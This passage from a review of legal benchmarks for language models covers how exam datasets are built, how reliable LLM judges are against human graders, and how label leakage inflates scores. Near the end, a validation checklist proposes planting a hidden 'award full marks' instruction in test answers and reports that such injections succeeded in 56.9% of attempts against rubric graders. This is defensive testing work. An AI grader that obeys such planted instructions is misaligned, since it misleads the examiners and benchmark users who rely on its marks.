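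Among the multiple-choice questions, by contrast, 91.5% concern Swiss law and 37.2% are in English, so at least three quarters of the English ones must concern Swiss law. Jurisdiction therefore cannot explain much of the 23-point gap between English and German that Gemini 2.5 Flash showed on multiple choice. Differences between the courses might explain more of it. In a subset of 385 multiple-choice questions, all on Swiss law, 35.6% are in English and the same share carry the label "interdisciplinary". These are probably the same questions, from a course such as Introduction to Swiss Law. An introductory course in English is likely to be easier than a specialised one in German.

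The jurisdiction labels are also rough, because the team appears to have assigned them by course. "International" includes 87 test questions from a course on US business law, which clearly belong there. But it also includes private international law, the rules on which country's law governs a cross-border dispute, and Switzerland sets those rules in a federal statute. The true Swiss share of the open questions is therefore probably somewhat above 62.8%.

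### Practice cases and new questions

German state examinations require long written opinions, so a few cases can make a demanding test. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) contains 81 public-law cases with model solutions from an exam-preparation course at the University of Passau. The cases imitate the state examination but are not official papers. The facts average 924 words and cite about four provisions, while the solutions average 7,080 words and cite about 52. A model therefore has to find nearly all the relevant law itself.

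The course authors list the topics in each case. There are 520 topics in all, and 83% of them appear in only one case. The collection covers public law broadly, but a low score on one case is weak evidence about any single topic. In both this collection and BenGER's larger German one, which comes partly from a law-student journal, an author's solution is one good answer, not an official one.

Lawyers who write new questions can test things that old exams do not, such as whether a model asks for a missing fact, as in the Singapore benchmark. Models also cannot have been trained on the questions before the builders publish them. But writing new questions takes lawyers' time, much of it spent on marking criteria. SG-LegalClarify has about eleven criteria for each original question. Chlapanis and colleagues considered detailed marking guides for Greece prohibitively expensive to write from scratch,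 so they had lawyers highlight the key passages in the existing solutions, which gave the LLM judge a guide with much less effort.

### From 1,672 PDF pages to 11,990 items

Even a complete official question bank takes work before a computer can use it. Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges publishes all the questions and answers for candidates for appeal-court judgeships in five PDFs. Ovcharov turned these 1,672 pages of tables into UA-JudgeExam.

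The text has to be exact, because a right and a wrong option can differ by one word. One question asks what a child under 14 may do without a parent. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". In Ukrainian the two adjectives, *dribni* and *rizni*, differ by a few letters.

The program that read the tables made three kinds of error. In 942 items it missed the cell with the question number, so two questions ran together into one record with eight options. A rule that discarded records without exactly four options would have deleted both questions without warning. Ovcharov separated them by looking for a new question that began while the program was still collecting options.

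Another 40 items dropped out because the PDF sometimes puts spaces between the letters of "incorrect", so the program did not recognise the word and lost the option beside it. A later extraction recovered all 40.

The spaces between words disappeared in 489 items. Ovcharov had compared the program's output with that of a second program, which shares no code with the first and rebuilds the tables from their ruled lines and the position of each word. But the comparison ignored spaces, because the programs rejoin hyphenated words differently, so it could not catch this error. The published scores use the defective text, and the release includes a corrected version. The defect affects right and wrong options about equally often, so it doesn't help models identify the answer.

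The second program confirmed the answer key for 98.4% of items, and the release lists the 192 items that failed at least one check. Agreement between the two programs shows that the copy is faithful, but the original contains errors. One question has a blank fourth option and four have two identical options, and Ovcharov left these as the commission published them. If one of two identical options is the key, a model can choose the correct text and still be marked wrong. Strong models can also answer many of the questions from the options alone, a weakness that faithful copying does not fix.

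### Copyright, privacy and release

Whether researchers may publish a test depends on who wrote it and in which country. Ukrainian law excludes official documents, including laws, decisions and state standards, from copyright. Ovcharov argues that the question bank is exempt because the commission published it as an annex to a decision, and on that basis redistributes all of it with attribution. This assumes that the annex has the same legal status as the decision, which is plausible but is Ovcharov's own reading. Article 9 of Taiwan's Copyright Act explicitly excludes questions from exams held under the law.

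Benchmark builders need permission to use solutions written by private authors. The Greek booklet may be reproduced for academic research only, so a company can't assume it may use the booklet's solutions to test a product. The Zurich law faculty gave the LEXam team permission to use its exams. The team says in its ethics statement that the use is exclusively for research, but the dataset carries the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse it, including commercially, as long as they give credit. Anyone planning a commercial use should ask the team which applies.

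Privacy is mostly a problem with data from court registries. Exam facts are invented, and the LEXam team left out students' answers, which would have been personal data. Taiwan's Judicial Yuan removes names before it publishes judgments, but a reader can sometimes still identify the parties by matching unusual facts to a newspaper report. Swiss researchers have studied automatic anonymisation of rulings and the risk that language models could identify the parties. Some court data comes with conditions for this reason. Ovcharov contrasts the Ukrainian bank with a national court corpus that Östling and colleagues (2023) released under restrictions worked out with institutional review.

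Zubaer and colleagues keep their 81 Passau cases private, mainly so that the solutions do not end up in training data. Chlapanis and colleagues hold back only the questions from the 2024 exams. Secrecy prevents outsiders from looking for errors. By contrast, Ovcharov's open release allowed an outside researcher to repeat part of the experiment and find a reply that the scoring program could misread, and Ovcharov corrected the program.

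### Whose score is the human score?

Human scores are available only where people have taken the same test, and even then the comparison with models is often weak. For Taiwan's multiple-choice exams, the ministry publishes only combined admission scores, which also cover subjects such as English and essay writing. Chen and colleagues estimate from these that a successful candidate needs roughly 70–80%, but this is not a measured score on the legal questions. For the essay questions, they have statistics on human scores from 2021 to 2024, but human examiners marked the candidates while LLM judges marked the models.

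The Greek figures have the same mismatch. Candidates averaged 7.78 out of 10, and the top 5% reached 8.87. Chlapanis and colleagues label the average "experts", but the candidates were law graduates trying to qualify as lawyers. They treat the comparison as illustrative, partly because participant statistics are missing for some exam papers.

The LEXam team tried to collect human answers to some open questions but decided against a comparison, because students write short answers under time pressure, the instructions for the LLM judge suit the longer answers that models write, and no student has taken all the courses. The team also gave 30 multiple-choice questions on Swiss law to a bachelor's student, who got 60% right, and a doctoral-level jurist, who got 80%. With so few questions, the jurist's true level could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, and one jurist cannot represent the whole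 profession. Even so, this is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to an experienced lawyer's score. Candidates for Ukraine's appeal courts probably have more experience, but Ovcharov has no scores from them.

### What the documentation should state

- Who wrote the answers, and whether official authority covers the final answer, the reasoning or the marks.
- How many original questions lie behind the items, if one original can produce several.
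- How many questions each filter removed and why, with contested questions in a separate file.
- The jurisdiction and language of every item, with a table that crosses the two.
- Who added labels such as the governing statute, what legal training they had and how often they agreed.
- How the builders checked the extracted text against the original, and which defects remain.
- The date on which the answers were correct law.
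- The licence, the legal basis for it, any personal data, and which items the builders hold back.
- Which people took the test, under what conditions, and who marked them.

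## How are written answers graded when experts disagree?

Two qualified graders can disagree about whether the same essay passes. Hufeld (2024) had 23 graders mark 15 answers from a beginners' mock exam in German law, with 15 or 16 of them marking each answer. They had a model solution but no scheme setting points for each part of it. Nagl and colleagues report that the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on the German scale of 0 to 18, and that only 42% of the marks fell within one point of the answer's mean. The pass mark is 4, so a gap of that size can separate a fail at 3 points from a pass at 9.

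American graders have disagreed just as much. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, a survey by the researcher who also led BenGER, describes an experiment from 1968 in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation in marks comes from differences between the essays. The average of all 17 professors had a reliability of 0.96. A standard formula links the two figures, where R is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders:

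reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

R was 0.63 for a single BenGER reviewer, which gives 0.84 for the average of three. By the same formula, a benchmark would need six reviewers per answer to reach 0.90, and few projects can afford that many.

A point scheme reduces disagreement between graders but doesn't remove it. In a German public-law mock exam that Nagl cites, graders without a scheme spread their marks for an answer over 5.25 points, while another group with a scheme spread theirs over 2.94. An LLM judge therefore has no single correct mark to reproduce, and its errors are hard to interpret without comparing them to the differences between human graders.

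### Correlation and kappa

Pearson's correlation, r, measures whether the judge's marks rise and fall with the human marks:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the judge's mark for answer i, yᵢ is the human mark, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result r is 1 if the two sets of marks lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Correlation doesn't show whether the judge's marks are too high or too low overall. A judge that gives every answer three points too many still has an r of 1 and leaves the ranking of models unchanged, but it turns a German fail with 1 point into a pass with 4.

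Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories such as pass and fail, with a correction for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of answers on which the two graders agree. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes an answer. If two graders each pass half of 30 answers and agree on 24 of them, pₒ is 0.8, pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. The correction for chance matters most when nearly all answers pass. If the examiners pass 90% of the answers and a judge passes all of them, the two agree on 90% of them, but pₑ is also 0.9 and kappa is 0.

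Researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement between graders on a scale with many grades. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

### How BenGER marks an answer

BenGER's full cases number 596: the 581 from the law-student journal and 15 that the team wrote itself. Its 531 short questions each ask for a yes or no with reasons. Nagl and colleagues tested 12 systems, six of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini served as the judge. For each full solution it received the case, a reference solution and the answer, and awarded up to 100 points on ten dimensions:

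| Dimension | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct result | 20 |
| Knowledge of definitions, provisions and legal disputes | 15 |
| Application to the facts | 15 |
| Spotting the issues | 10 |
| Choice and order of the legal bases | 10 |
| Attention to the difficult points | 10 |
| Method (the four steps of the opinion style) | 10 |
| Structure | 5 |
| Language and terminology | 3 |
| Citation form and care | 2 |

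Under the instructions, the judge should give comparable points to a defensible solution that departs from the reference, and should not penalize the same mistake twice. A fixed table then converts the points into a German grade. An answer with 50 points gets a 4, the lowest pass. Grades 0 to 3 cover scores from 0 to 49 and grades 4 to 18 cover the rest, so just above the pass mark, three or four more points raise the grade by one.

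On the journal cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 83% of the time, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Opus 4.7 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed half. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 45%, and Llama 4 passed 4%.

The 15 new cases also went to 33 people at an event called the Benchathon. They were mostly law students, graduates and trainee lawyers, with five laypeople. For each case, they had two hours and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The 65 solutions written without AI averaged 50.0 points and 52% passed, while the 155 written with AI averaged 65.7 points and 88% passed.

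Participants could skip cases, and less experienced participants skipped more of the cases they had to solve without AI, so the 15.7-point gap probably understates the benefit of AI help. Among the 23 people who submitted both kinds of solution, the gain was 13.1 points. But the best closed models working alone averaged 65.8, almost exactly the same as people with AI help. The team did not record which tools participants used or how much of the text the AI wrote, so many participants may have mainly handed in a model's answer.

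### Can the judge stand in for a reviewer?

To check the judge, Nagl and colleagues took three solutions to each of the 15 new cases: one by an unaided person, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three reviewers marked each of the 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. The person who wrote each case, and so knew the intended solution, also marked the three solutions to it.

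On the 30 solutions written by people, the judge's marks correlated with the reviewers' average at r = 0.76, and its agreement with them on pass or fail had a kappa of 0.60. On average, the judge was almost exactly as strict as the reviewers, but its mark for a typical answer was 10.8 points, or 2.7 grades, away from their average. The reviewers' highest and lowest marks for an answer were 23.9 points apart on average. Agreement was weaker on the 15 solutions written by models, with r = 0.64 and a kappa of 0.40.

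METEOR, a formula that scores how many words an answer shares with the reference solution, correlated with the reviewers about as well as the judge did. The judge's correlation was 0.76, while METEOR's was 0.71 on the solutions by people and 0.78 on those by models. METEOR doesn't assess legal reasoning, but thorough answers probably use more of the expected vocabulary, and longer ones have more chances to do so. The samples are small, but they show that a judge can correlate well with lawyers without following the argument.

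Nagl and colleagues therefore also used the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror published in 2025. It measures whether a judge could take the place of one human reviewer:

1. Leave out one reviewer and keep the marks of the other two.
2. For each answer, compare how far the omitted reviewer and the judge are from those two marks. Suppose the reviewers gave 55, 60 and 70 points and the judge gave 58. If the reviewer who gave 70 is left out, the judge is closer to the other two and wins that answer.
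3. Count how often the judge is at least as close as the reviewer, and how often the reviewer is at least as close as the judge.
4. Check statistically whether the judge's share is less than 0.15 below the reviewer's. The allowance reflects the lower cost of a model.
5. Repeat this for every reviewer. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The table shows how often the judge was at least as close as each reviewer.

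| Reviewer | Answers by people | Judge at least as close | Answers by models | Judge at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 57% | 7 | 29% |
| 2 | 19 | 68% | 11 | 9% |
| 3 | 15 | 73% | 9 | 67% |
| 4 | 21 | 62% | 9 | 56% |
| 5 | 21 | 48% | 9 | 44% |

On answers written by people, the judge's results were statistically clear against reviewers 2, 3 and 4. It therefore succeeded against three of five reviewers, a score of 0.60, and passed. On answers written by models, it succeeded against none, a score of 0.00. The team repeated the test with the case author's mark as the only reference and an allowance of 0.20, and got the same scores.

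The small sample explains part of the failure. The judge was at least as close as reviewer 3 on 67% of the nine answers by models, but nine answers are too few to establish much. Sample size doesn't explain the result for reviewer 2, where the judge was at least as close on only one of 11 answers. The reviewers also didn't disagree more about answers by models, since one reviewer's reliability was 0.69 on those answers, compared with 0.63 overall. The judge seems to be worse at marking answers by models.

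Some other judges were also too generous. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers by people 6.8 points more than the reviewers did, and answers by models 18.2 points more. A model's answer worth 50 points would then get 68, which raises its grade from 4 to 9. None of the six judges the team tried met the standard for grading answers by models, though Claude Opus 4.7 came closest with 0.20.

This matters because a benchmark's leaderboard scores answers written by models. However, the ranking barely depends on the judge. When the other five judges marked the 12 systems, their rankings correlated with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 to 0.97. The pass rate for the same answers was 58% with Opus as the judge and 88% with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. BenGER is therefore good evidence about which systems write better German case solutions, but weak evidence about how many would pass.

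Even the 0.60 on answers by people is uncertain. Each of the five reviewers accounts for 0.20 of the score, so a worse result for one of them could have lowered it to 0.40, a fail. The score rose to 0.80 when the team left out two solutions that Opus had failed to score, and resampling the solutions gave a range from 0.15 to 0.95. The test's developers recommend 50 to 100 answers per reviewer, but these reviewers had only 7 to 21 in each group. Nagl and colleagues therefore call the pass a promising direction rather than an established result.

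### When the marking rules are silent

Averages can also hide a disagreement that has a specific legal cause. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 LLM judges grade 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. For each answer, all graders received the same question, model answer and official marking regulation.

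Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two graders, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading LLM judges. The whole difference came from one of the three questions, on whether a company is bound when a director acts without authority, so it is not good evidence that the models grade more reliably in general. On the other two questions, the examiners agreed with one another about as well as the judges did, at 0.75.

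Under section 1023 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code, the company is normally not bound, but section 1023/1 protects outsiders who acted in good faith. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only section 1023, omitting the decisive exception. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. The regulation places answers with a correct conclusion in bands by the quality of their reasoning, but it doesn't specify whether reasoning without the decisive exception is "good" (7–8) or "unusable" (0–1), so both readings are defensible.

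Of the 26 models used as judges, 22 gave these answers marks in or near the range of the two generous examiners. Three marked between the generous and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3, and it did so inconsistently. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and those that scored higher were no more likely to mark like the strict examiner.

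Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that the usual way of choosing a judge, picking the model closest to the average human mark, makes this worse. It rejects any model that shares the minority view, and the high agreement among the remaining judges then looks like reliability. The argument is sound, but its only evidence is three answers to one question, and three examiners are too few to show whether the strict reading is rare or common among Thai examiners.

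### What a judge needs to be told

Much of the difference between good and bad model graders comes from what they are given besides the answer. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models mark 87 solutions by German students, 16 from a timed mock exam about a city's ban on feeding pigeons and 71 from a take-home criminal-law case. The table shows how closely the marks from GPT-5, the best grader, agreed with the human marks, measured by weighted kappa.

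| What GPT-5 received | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| A bare instruction to grade | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Instructions and the sample solution | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Instructions and the point scheme | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Instructions, sample solution and point scheme | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The point scheme helped the judge more than the sample solution did, although it contains less legal content. A sample solution shows a perfect answer, but the judge has to guess how many points to deduct for a missing section. Cope and colleagues, as summarised by Nagl, found a similar result with 205 scripts from US law exams. GPT-5's marks correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 with one.

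In public law, the kappa of 0.91 equals the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who used the same scheme. This figure comes from 16 answers to one case, and with so few answers, kappas for random marks typically varied by 0.37 from one run to the next. GPT-5 missed the instructor's mark by two points or more on a third of these answers, and on 58% of the answers in criminal law.

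The two exams differ in too many ways to support Al Zubaer and colleagues' suggestion that criminal law is harder to grade, and the exam format could account for the entire gap. The criminal-law students had months instead of five hours and wrote more than four times as much, and someone other than the instructor drew up the point scheme afterwards.

Another remedy is to combine several judges. The LEXam team uses a panel of models for the Zurich exams and found that taking the lowest of their marks can improve the result. When Al Zubaer and colleagues did this with three smaller open-weight models, the kappa in criminal law was 0.49, compared with 0.34 for the best single model. With three larger models, the median worked better than the minimum. Taking the lowest mark corrects for judges that are too generous, but it also lets one judge that is far too harsh determine the grades.

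LEXam's LLM judge passed the alternative annotator test against three experts. The experts agreed with each other only moderately (weighted kappa 0.49), which makes the test easier to pass, because a judge just has to be about as close to the experts as they are to one another. The result shows that the judge is no worse than another expert from that group, but its marks could still be inaccurate.

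### Marking point by point

Official answer points for Taiwan's essay questions let a reader check what each mark is for. The weakness is that the LLM judges sometimes have to decide how much each point is worth. Suppose a question is worth 20 marks and has four points. One judge weights them 8, 4, 4 and 4, and another 4, 4, 4 and 8. An answer that covers only the first two points gets 12 marks from the first judge and 8 from the second, even though both agree on what it contains. Fixing the weights before marking starts would remove this difference.

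A list of points also works poorly for answers that take a different route. Suppose a case asks whether a contract exists, for 4 points, and what damages are owed under it, for 6. A student who argues defensibly that there is no contract never reaches the damages. Marking the answer out of 10 caps it at 4, and marking it out of 4 can give full marks for much less work. German exam law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, so somebody has to decide in advance how such an answer can earn a comparable total. Nagl found no study that had tested an LLM judge on answers like this.

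An answer can meet many grading criteria and still deserve to fail because of a fundamental mistake. In a Polish study of the exam for a public-procurement appeals board, models wrote three judgments. The official committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90.

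### Exam answers and real cases

The studies so far concern exams, where a reference answer exists. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tested its automatic grader on legal arguments that models wrote about the facts of real Chinese judgments. The grader's marks correlated with those of human reviewers at 0.910 on 2,240 exam answers, but with the average mark of two practising lawyers at only 0.312 on 280 arguments about real cases.

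The two lawyers also disagreed with each other, with weighted kappas between 0.56 and 0.68 on the three parts of the rubric. Kappa and correlation are different measures, but the judge appears to have agreed with the lawyers much less than they agreed with each other. Averaging over each model's answers raised the correlation to 0.703, since errors on single answers partly cancel. That is enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to rank those near the top.

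The judge was a version of GPT-5.5, and it ranked two GPT-5.5 systems first and second on the real cases, with 92.8 and 91.0 points out of 100. The lawyers gave the same two systems 77.9 and 79.6, which placed them behind six others. The lawyers graded only ten of the 276 prompts, so part of the difference may be chance. Han and colleagues hid the systems' names from the judge but acknowledge that it may still favour the style of models from its own family.

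The real-case result may also reflect the type of task. Each exam answer came with a reference that settled most of what the judge had to decide. The real-case prompts asked models to argue for or against the court's decision, which can be done well in many ways. The same judge could therefore be reliable on the exam questions and unreliable on the real cases within a single benchmark.

### Which judgments can a model make?

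A language model can check whether an answer contains the points on a fixed list, as long as a lawyer wrote the list and set the weight of each point. It can also rank systems based on hundreds of answers if a second model from another developer produces roughly the same ranking. Ordinary software should add up the points and convert them into a grade, since language models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes.

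Lawyers should decide what earns points, which alternative solutions are defensible and which mistakes are serious enough to fail an answer. They should also mark any answer whose individual grade matters, particularly one near the pass mark, and a sample of open-ended analyses that have no reference solution.

If a benchmark only has to rank systems, comparing answers in pairs may work better than awarding points. Nagl describes an experiment in which practising attorneys judged answers that researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. When the attorneys picked the better of two answers, their choices closely matched the intended order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 when they used a rubric. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs, but its correlation was only 0.38. Real systems seldom differ so clearly in overall quality, because one may spot more issues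 while another argues better. Pairwise choices also don't include reasons that anyone can check.

Grading requirements are stricter for students' exams than for benchmarks. German examiners must read and assess every exam script themselves, and from December 2027 the EU's AI Act will impose duties such as human oversight on universities that use AI to evaluate exams. Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using LLM judges for practice feedback and benchmarks, but only as assistants to the examiner when a grade counts.

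### Checking a judge in a new jurisdiction

A judge that works for German exams needs a fresh check elsewhere. Nagl and colleagues warn against applying their rubric outside German law, and the Thai disagreement came from a gap in one country's marking rules. The failures above suggest what such a check should include:

- **Enough marks.** With 100 answers, three blind reviews of each and six local lawyers, every lawyer marks 50 answers, the lower end of what the replacement test's developers recommend. Ten lawyers with 50 answers each would be better, because one person would then have less influence on the result.
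- **The right answers.** Most of the sample should come from models like those on the leaderboard, with separate results for answers by people.
- **The human disagreement, question by question.** When lawyers split into two camps, the builders should publish both sets of marks and find out whether the marking rules are silent on the point.
- **Several measures.** Correlation shows whether a ranking is sound, the average difference in marks shows whether the judge is too generous, and kappa at the pass mark shows whether it passes the right answers.
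- **A crude comparison.** If counting shared words agrees with the lawyers as well as the judge does, the judge has not yet shown that it understands the law.
- **Planted difficulties.** These should include a defensible alternative solution, a correct result without the decisive article, a polished answer with a fundamental error and an answer with a hidden instruction to award full marks. Across the rubric-based graders in one study that Nagl cites, such instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on average.

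The check applies only to the version of the judge that was tested. When Al Zubaer and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the same public-law scripts, sample solution and point scheme, weighted kappa was 0.91 for GPT-5 and 0.36 for GPT-5.1. A benchmark that switched to GPT-5.1 without repeating the check would have replaced its best grader with a poor one.

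## Can a model score well without understanding the case?

A Polish judgment opens with the heading WYROK, which means "judgment". A model given that text and asked to identify the type of decision only has to copy that word. Many national benchmarks are prone to this flaw, known as label leakage, because their labels come from court metadata that also appears in the decisions. In benchmarks built from state exams, the wrong options may be so easy to spot that a model can choose the right one without seeing the question. Accuracy with the question hidden is called the option-only score.

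Much of the evidence on both flaws comes from one researcher, Ovcharov. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured label leakage in court decisions from five countries, and a separate study measured option-only scores on the Ukrainian judges' exam. The papers list two companies, LawRider Ltd and LEX AI, as the author's affiliations. Neither company's products are among the models tested, and the data, predictions and code for both studies are public, so outsiders can repeat the work.

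### A keyword search with no model

Multi-Legal-Bench takes decisions from the court registries of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Its tasks come from UA-Legal-Bench, the Ukrainian benchmark, and include naming the type of court, the form of the decision, its subject area and the outcome. Not every registry has the data for every task, so models can be compared on 12 combinations of country and classification task.

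For each of them, Ovcharov calculated two scores that need no language model:

1. The majority baseline always gives the most common label. Half of the 998 Dutch documents are court rulings and half are advisory opinions, so it scores 50%.
2. The keyword scan searches the first 1,500 characters of the text for the names of the possible labels and returns the longest name it finds. If it finds none, it gives the most common label.

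On the Dutch task the scan scored 96%, because the documents usually state which of the two types they are. It scored 84% on the type of French court and 66% on the form of Polish decisions, where always choosing the most common answer would score 33%.

The Polish sample contains equal numbers of orders, judgments and judgments with written reasons. The scan can distinguish orders from judgments by their headings, but it probably labels every judgment with reasons as a plain judgment, which would explain why it scored 66%, or about two thirds. The seven models in the first round of tests scored between 67% and 74%, only slightly better than this search function.

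Some of the leakage came from how Ovcharov collected the data. The Lithuanian documents had a header from the court portal that stated the type of case. Removing the header cut the scan's score on that task from 75% to 49%.

### What happens when the label names disappear?

A high scan score shows that the answer is in the text, but a model might reach the same answer in another way. Ovcharov tested this on the six tasks where the scan had beaten the majority baseline:

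1. List the label names with their grammatical forms, such as *wyrok*, *wyroku* and *wyrokiem* in Polish.
2. Cut each decision to the first 6,000 characters, as in the original test, and replace every listed word with a placeholder. This hid 6 to 10 words per document on average. In the Dutch documents, also hide the court code inside the case number.
3. Run the scan again to check that the names are gone. Its score fell to about the majority baseline or below in all six tasks.
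4. Give the masked documents to the same nine models and compare each model's two scores.

The table shows accuracy in %, with the lowest and highest of the nine models.

| Task | Majority baseline | Scan | Scan, masked | Models | Models, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, form of document | 50 | 96 | 51 | 99–100 | 52–100 |
| France, type of court | 33 | 84 | 33 | 99–100 | 92–100 |
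| Poland, form of decision | 33 | 66 | 33 | 67–74 | 57–71 |
| France, form of decision | 21 | 45 | 17 | 54–78 | 31–75 |
| Lithuania, type of case | 25 | 49 | 25 | 73–99 | 50–96 |
| Czech Republic, form of decision | 50 | 56 | 46 | 58–96 | 45–91 |

Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 comparisons (nine models on six tasks). Significance was judged with McNemar's test, which uses only the documents that a model got right in one run and wrong in the other. If masking made no difference, about as many answers should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Ovcharov used a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, because 54 tests at that level would produce two or three false positives by chance.

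The largest fall was on the Dutch task, where Alibaba's Qwen3 32B went from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than giving the same answer every time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 100% to 99.5%. Before the names were masked, all nine models scored within 0.6 points of one another. Masking widened the gap between the best and worst model to 47.6 points, and the gap grew in the other five tasks too.

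Leakage also changed which model came first. In the original test, Qwen3 235B significantly led all other models on the form of French decisions, and Mistral Large 3 did so on the type of Lithuanian case. Without the label names, they lost 11.8 and 10.0 points respectively, and Claude Sonnet 5 beat every other model on both tasks, by 8.8 and 7.1 points. Sonnet 5 stayed within one point of its original score on five of the six tasks and lost 4.2 points on the Czech task.

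Reading the heading is a good way for a registry to sort its own documents, and the original scores are the relevant ones for that use. They are misleading if a buyer takes them as evidence that a model understands court decisions.

Masked scores also measure understanding imperfectly. The Dutch metadata still showed the name of the office that writes every advisory opinion, and Ovcharov believes the successful models used it. Masking also lowers some scores for reasons unrelated to law. Without the label name, Claude Haiku 4.5 more often answered the Lithuanian question with a paragraph instead of one word (226 times out of 997, up from 89), and the scoring program reads only the first line. Gaps in the text may also lower scores, and hiding the same number of unrelated words would show by how much.

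### One task name, several legal tasks

Comparing countries requires the task to be the same in each. Multi-Legal-Bench uses one name, court-type classification, for the following questions:

| Country | What the prompt asks for | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| France | Type of court | Supreme court, court of appeal, first-instance court |
| Netherlands | Type of procedure | Appeal, single judge, panel of judges, cassation, provisional, summary |
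| Lithuania | Type of case | Criminal, civil, administrative, administrative offence |
| Poland | Type of court | Administrative, ordinary, common, supreme, appeal chamber, constitutional |
| Czech Republic | Type of court | Constitutional, supreme, supreme administrative |

The Lithuanian and Dutch questions are different tasks, so a higher score on the Lithuanian one doesn't show that a model handles Lithuanian law better. The Czech version measures nothing because all 332 decisions in the sample came from the Constitutional Court, so Ovcharov excludes it from the comparisons.

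The Polish options are probably flawed. "Common" and "ordinary" normally describe the same Polish courts, yet each label is applied to a third of the sample, and a model can't tell from the prompt which one applies. All nine models did badly here, and the confusing labels may be the main reason.

Models that predict the outcome of French cases see only the facts, which may contain little that bears on the result. The Cour de cassation, France's supreme court for civil and criminal cases, issued 93% of the decisions. It checks whether the lower court applied the law correctly and does not decide the facts again. The best model scored 44%, against a majority baseline of 32%, and part of this poor result may be due to the task rather than the models.

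Registry labels can also be unsuitable as benchmark answers. In a task on the form of French decisions, 165 of the 787 documents are labelled "other", but 112 of these are Cour de cassation decisions that are in substance *arrêts*, the ordinary form of judgment by a higher court. The models mostly answered *arrêt* and scored between 0% and 2.4% on the 165 documents. Excluding those documents raises accuracy on the task from 54–78% to 69–98%.

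Accuracy varies with the level of the court, even among documents with the same label. Models were 12.7 points less accurate at naming the subject area of Dutch appeal decisions than of first-instance ones, but 5.9 points more accurate at naming the type of case for Lithuanian appeal decisions than for first-instance ones. Benchmarks that mix court levels in different proportions can therefore differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the country's law or language.

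### Facts written by a court that has already decided

A judgment still contains clues to its result after the result is removed. Judges write the facts section after they have decided, and they select facts that support the decision. In one Indian dataset, a model must name the relevant sections of the penal code from a case description. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) reprints a sample case, which ends by stating that both of the appellants' arguments fail. Taiwan's judgment-prediction task also relies on facts that courts wrote as part of their judgments.

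In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and Mcbride survey more than 150 papers and report that only about 7% actually predict court decisions. The best solution is to use documents that existed before the judgment, such as the claim form, but courts seldom publish them.

A common-law country supplies the most detailed experiment. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, took 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal and predicted whether each claim won, lost or ended in some other way. Their main program was a simple classifier that learns which three-word phrases go with which outcome. A language model marked 200 of the 5,000 phrases as giving the outcome away, for example "claimant failed to". The researchers then trained and tested the classifier in four ways:

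| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.1 |
| Trained on all phrases, giveaways removed from the test | 60.9 |
| Giveaways removed from both training and test | 61.6 |

The score is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. Two employment-law specialists given the same short summaries scored about 51. A program that looked only at giveaway phrases scored higher than they did, which is a good reason to distrust claims that software predicts cases better than lawyers.

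Watson and colleagues conclude that models can still extract a useful signal once the phrases are gone. The evidence for this is weaker because the list of phrases is unreliable. When a law professor checked 30 of them, the language model's classification matched the professor's for only 53%. The list also includes "unauthorised deduction from", part of the name of a common type of claim about unpaid wages. The classifier may have partly learned which types of claim tend to win, and the remaining 4,800 phrases may still contain clues that the list missed.

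### Correct answers marked wrong

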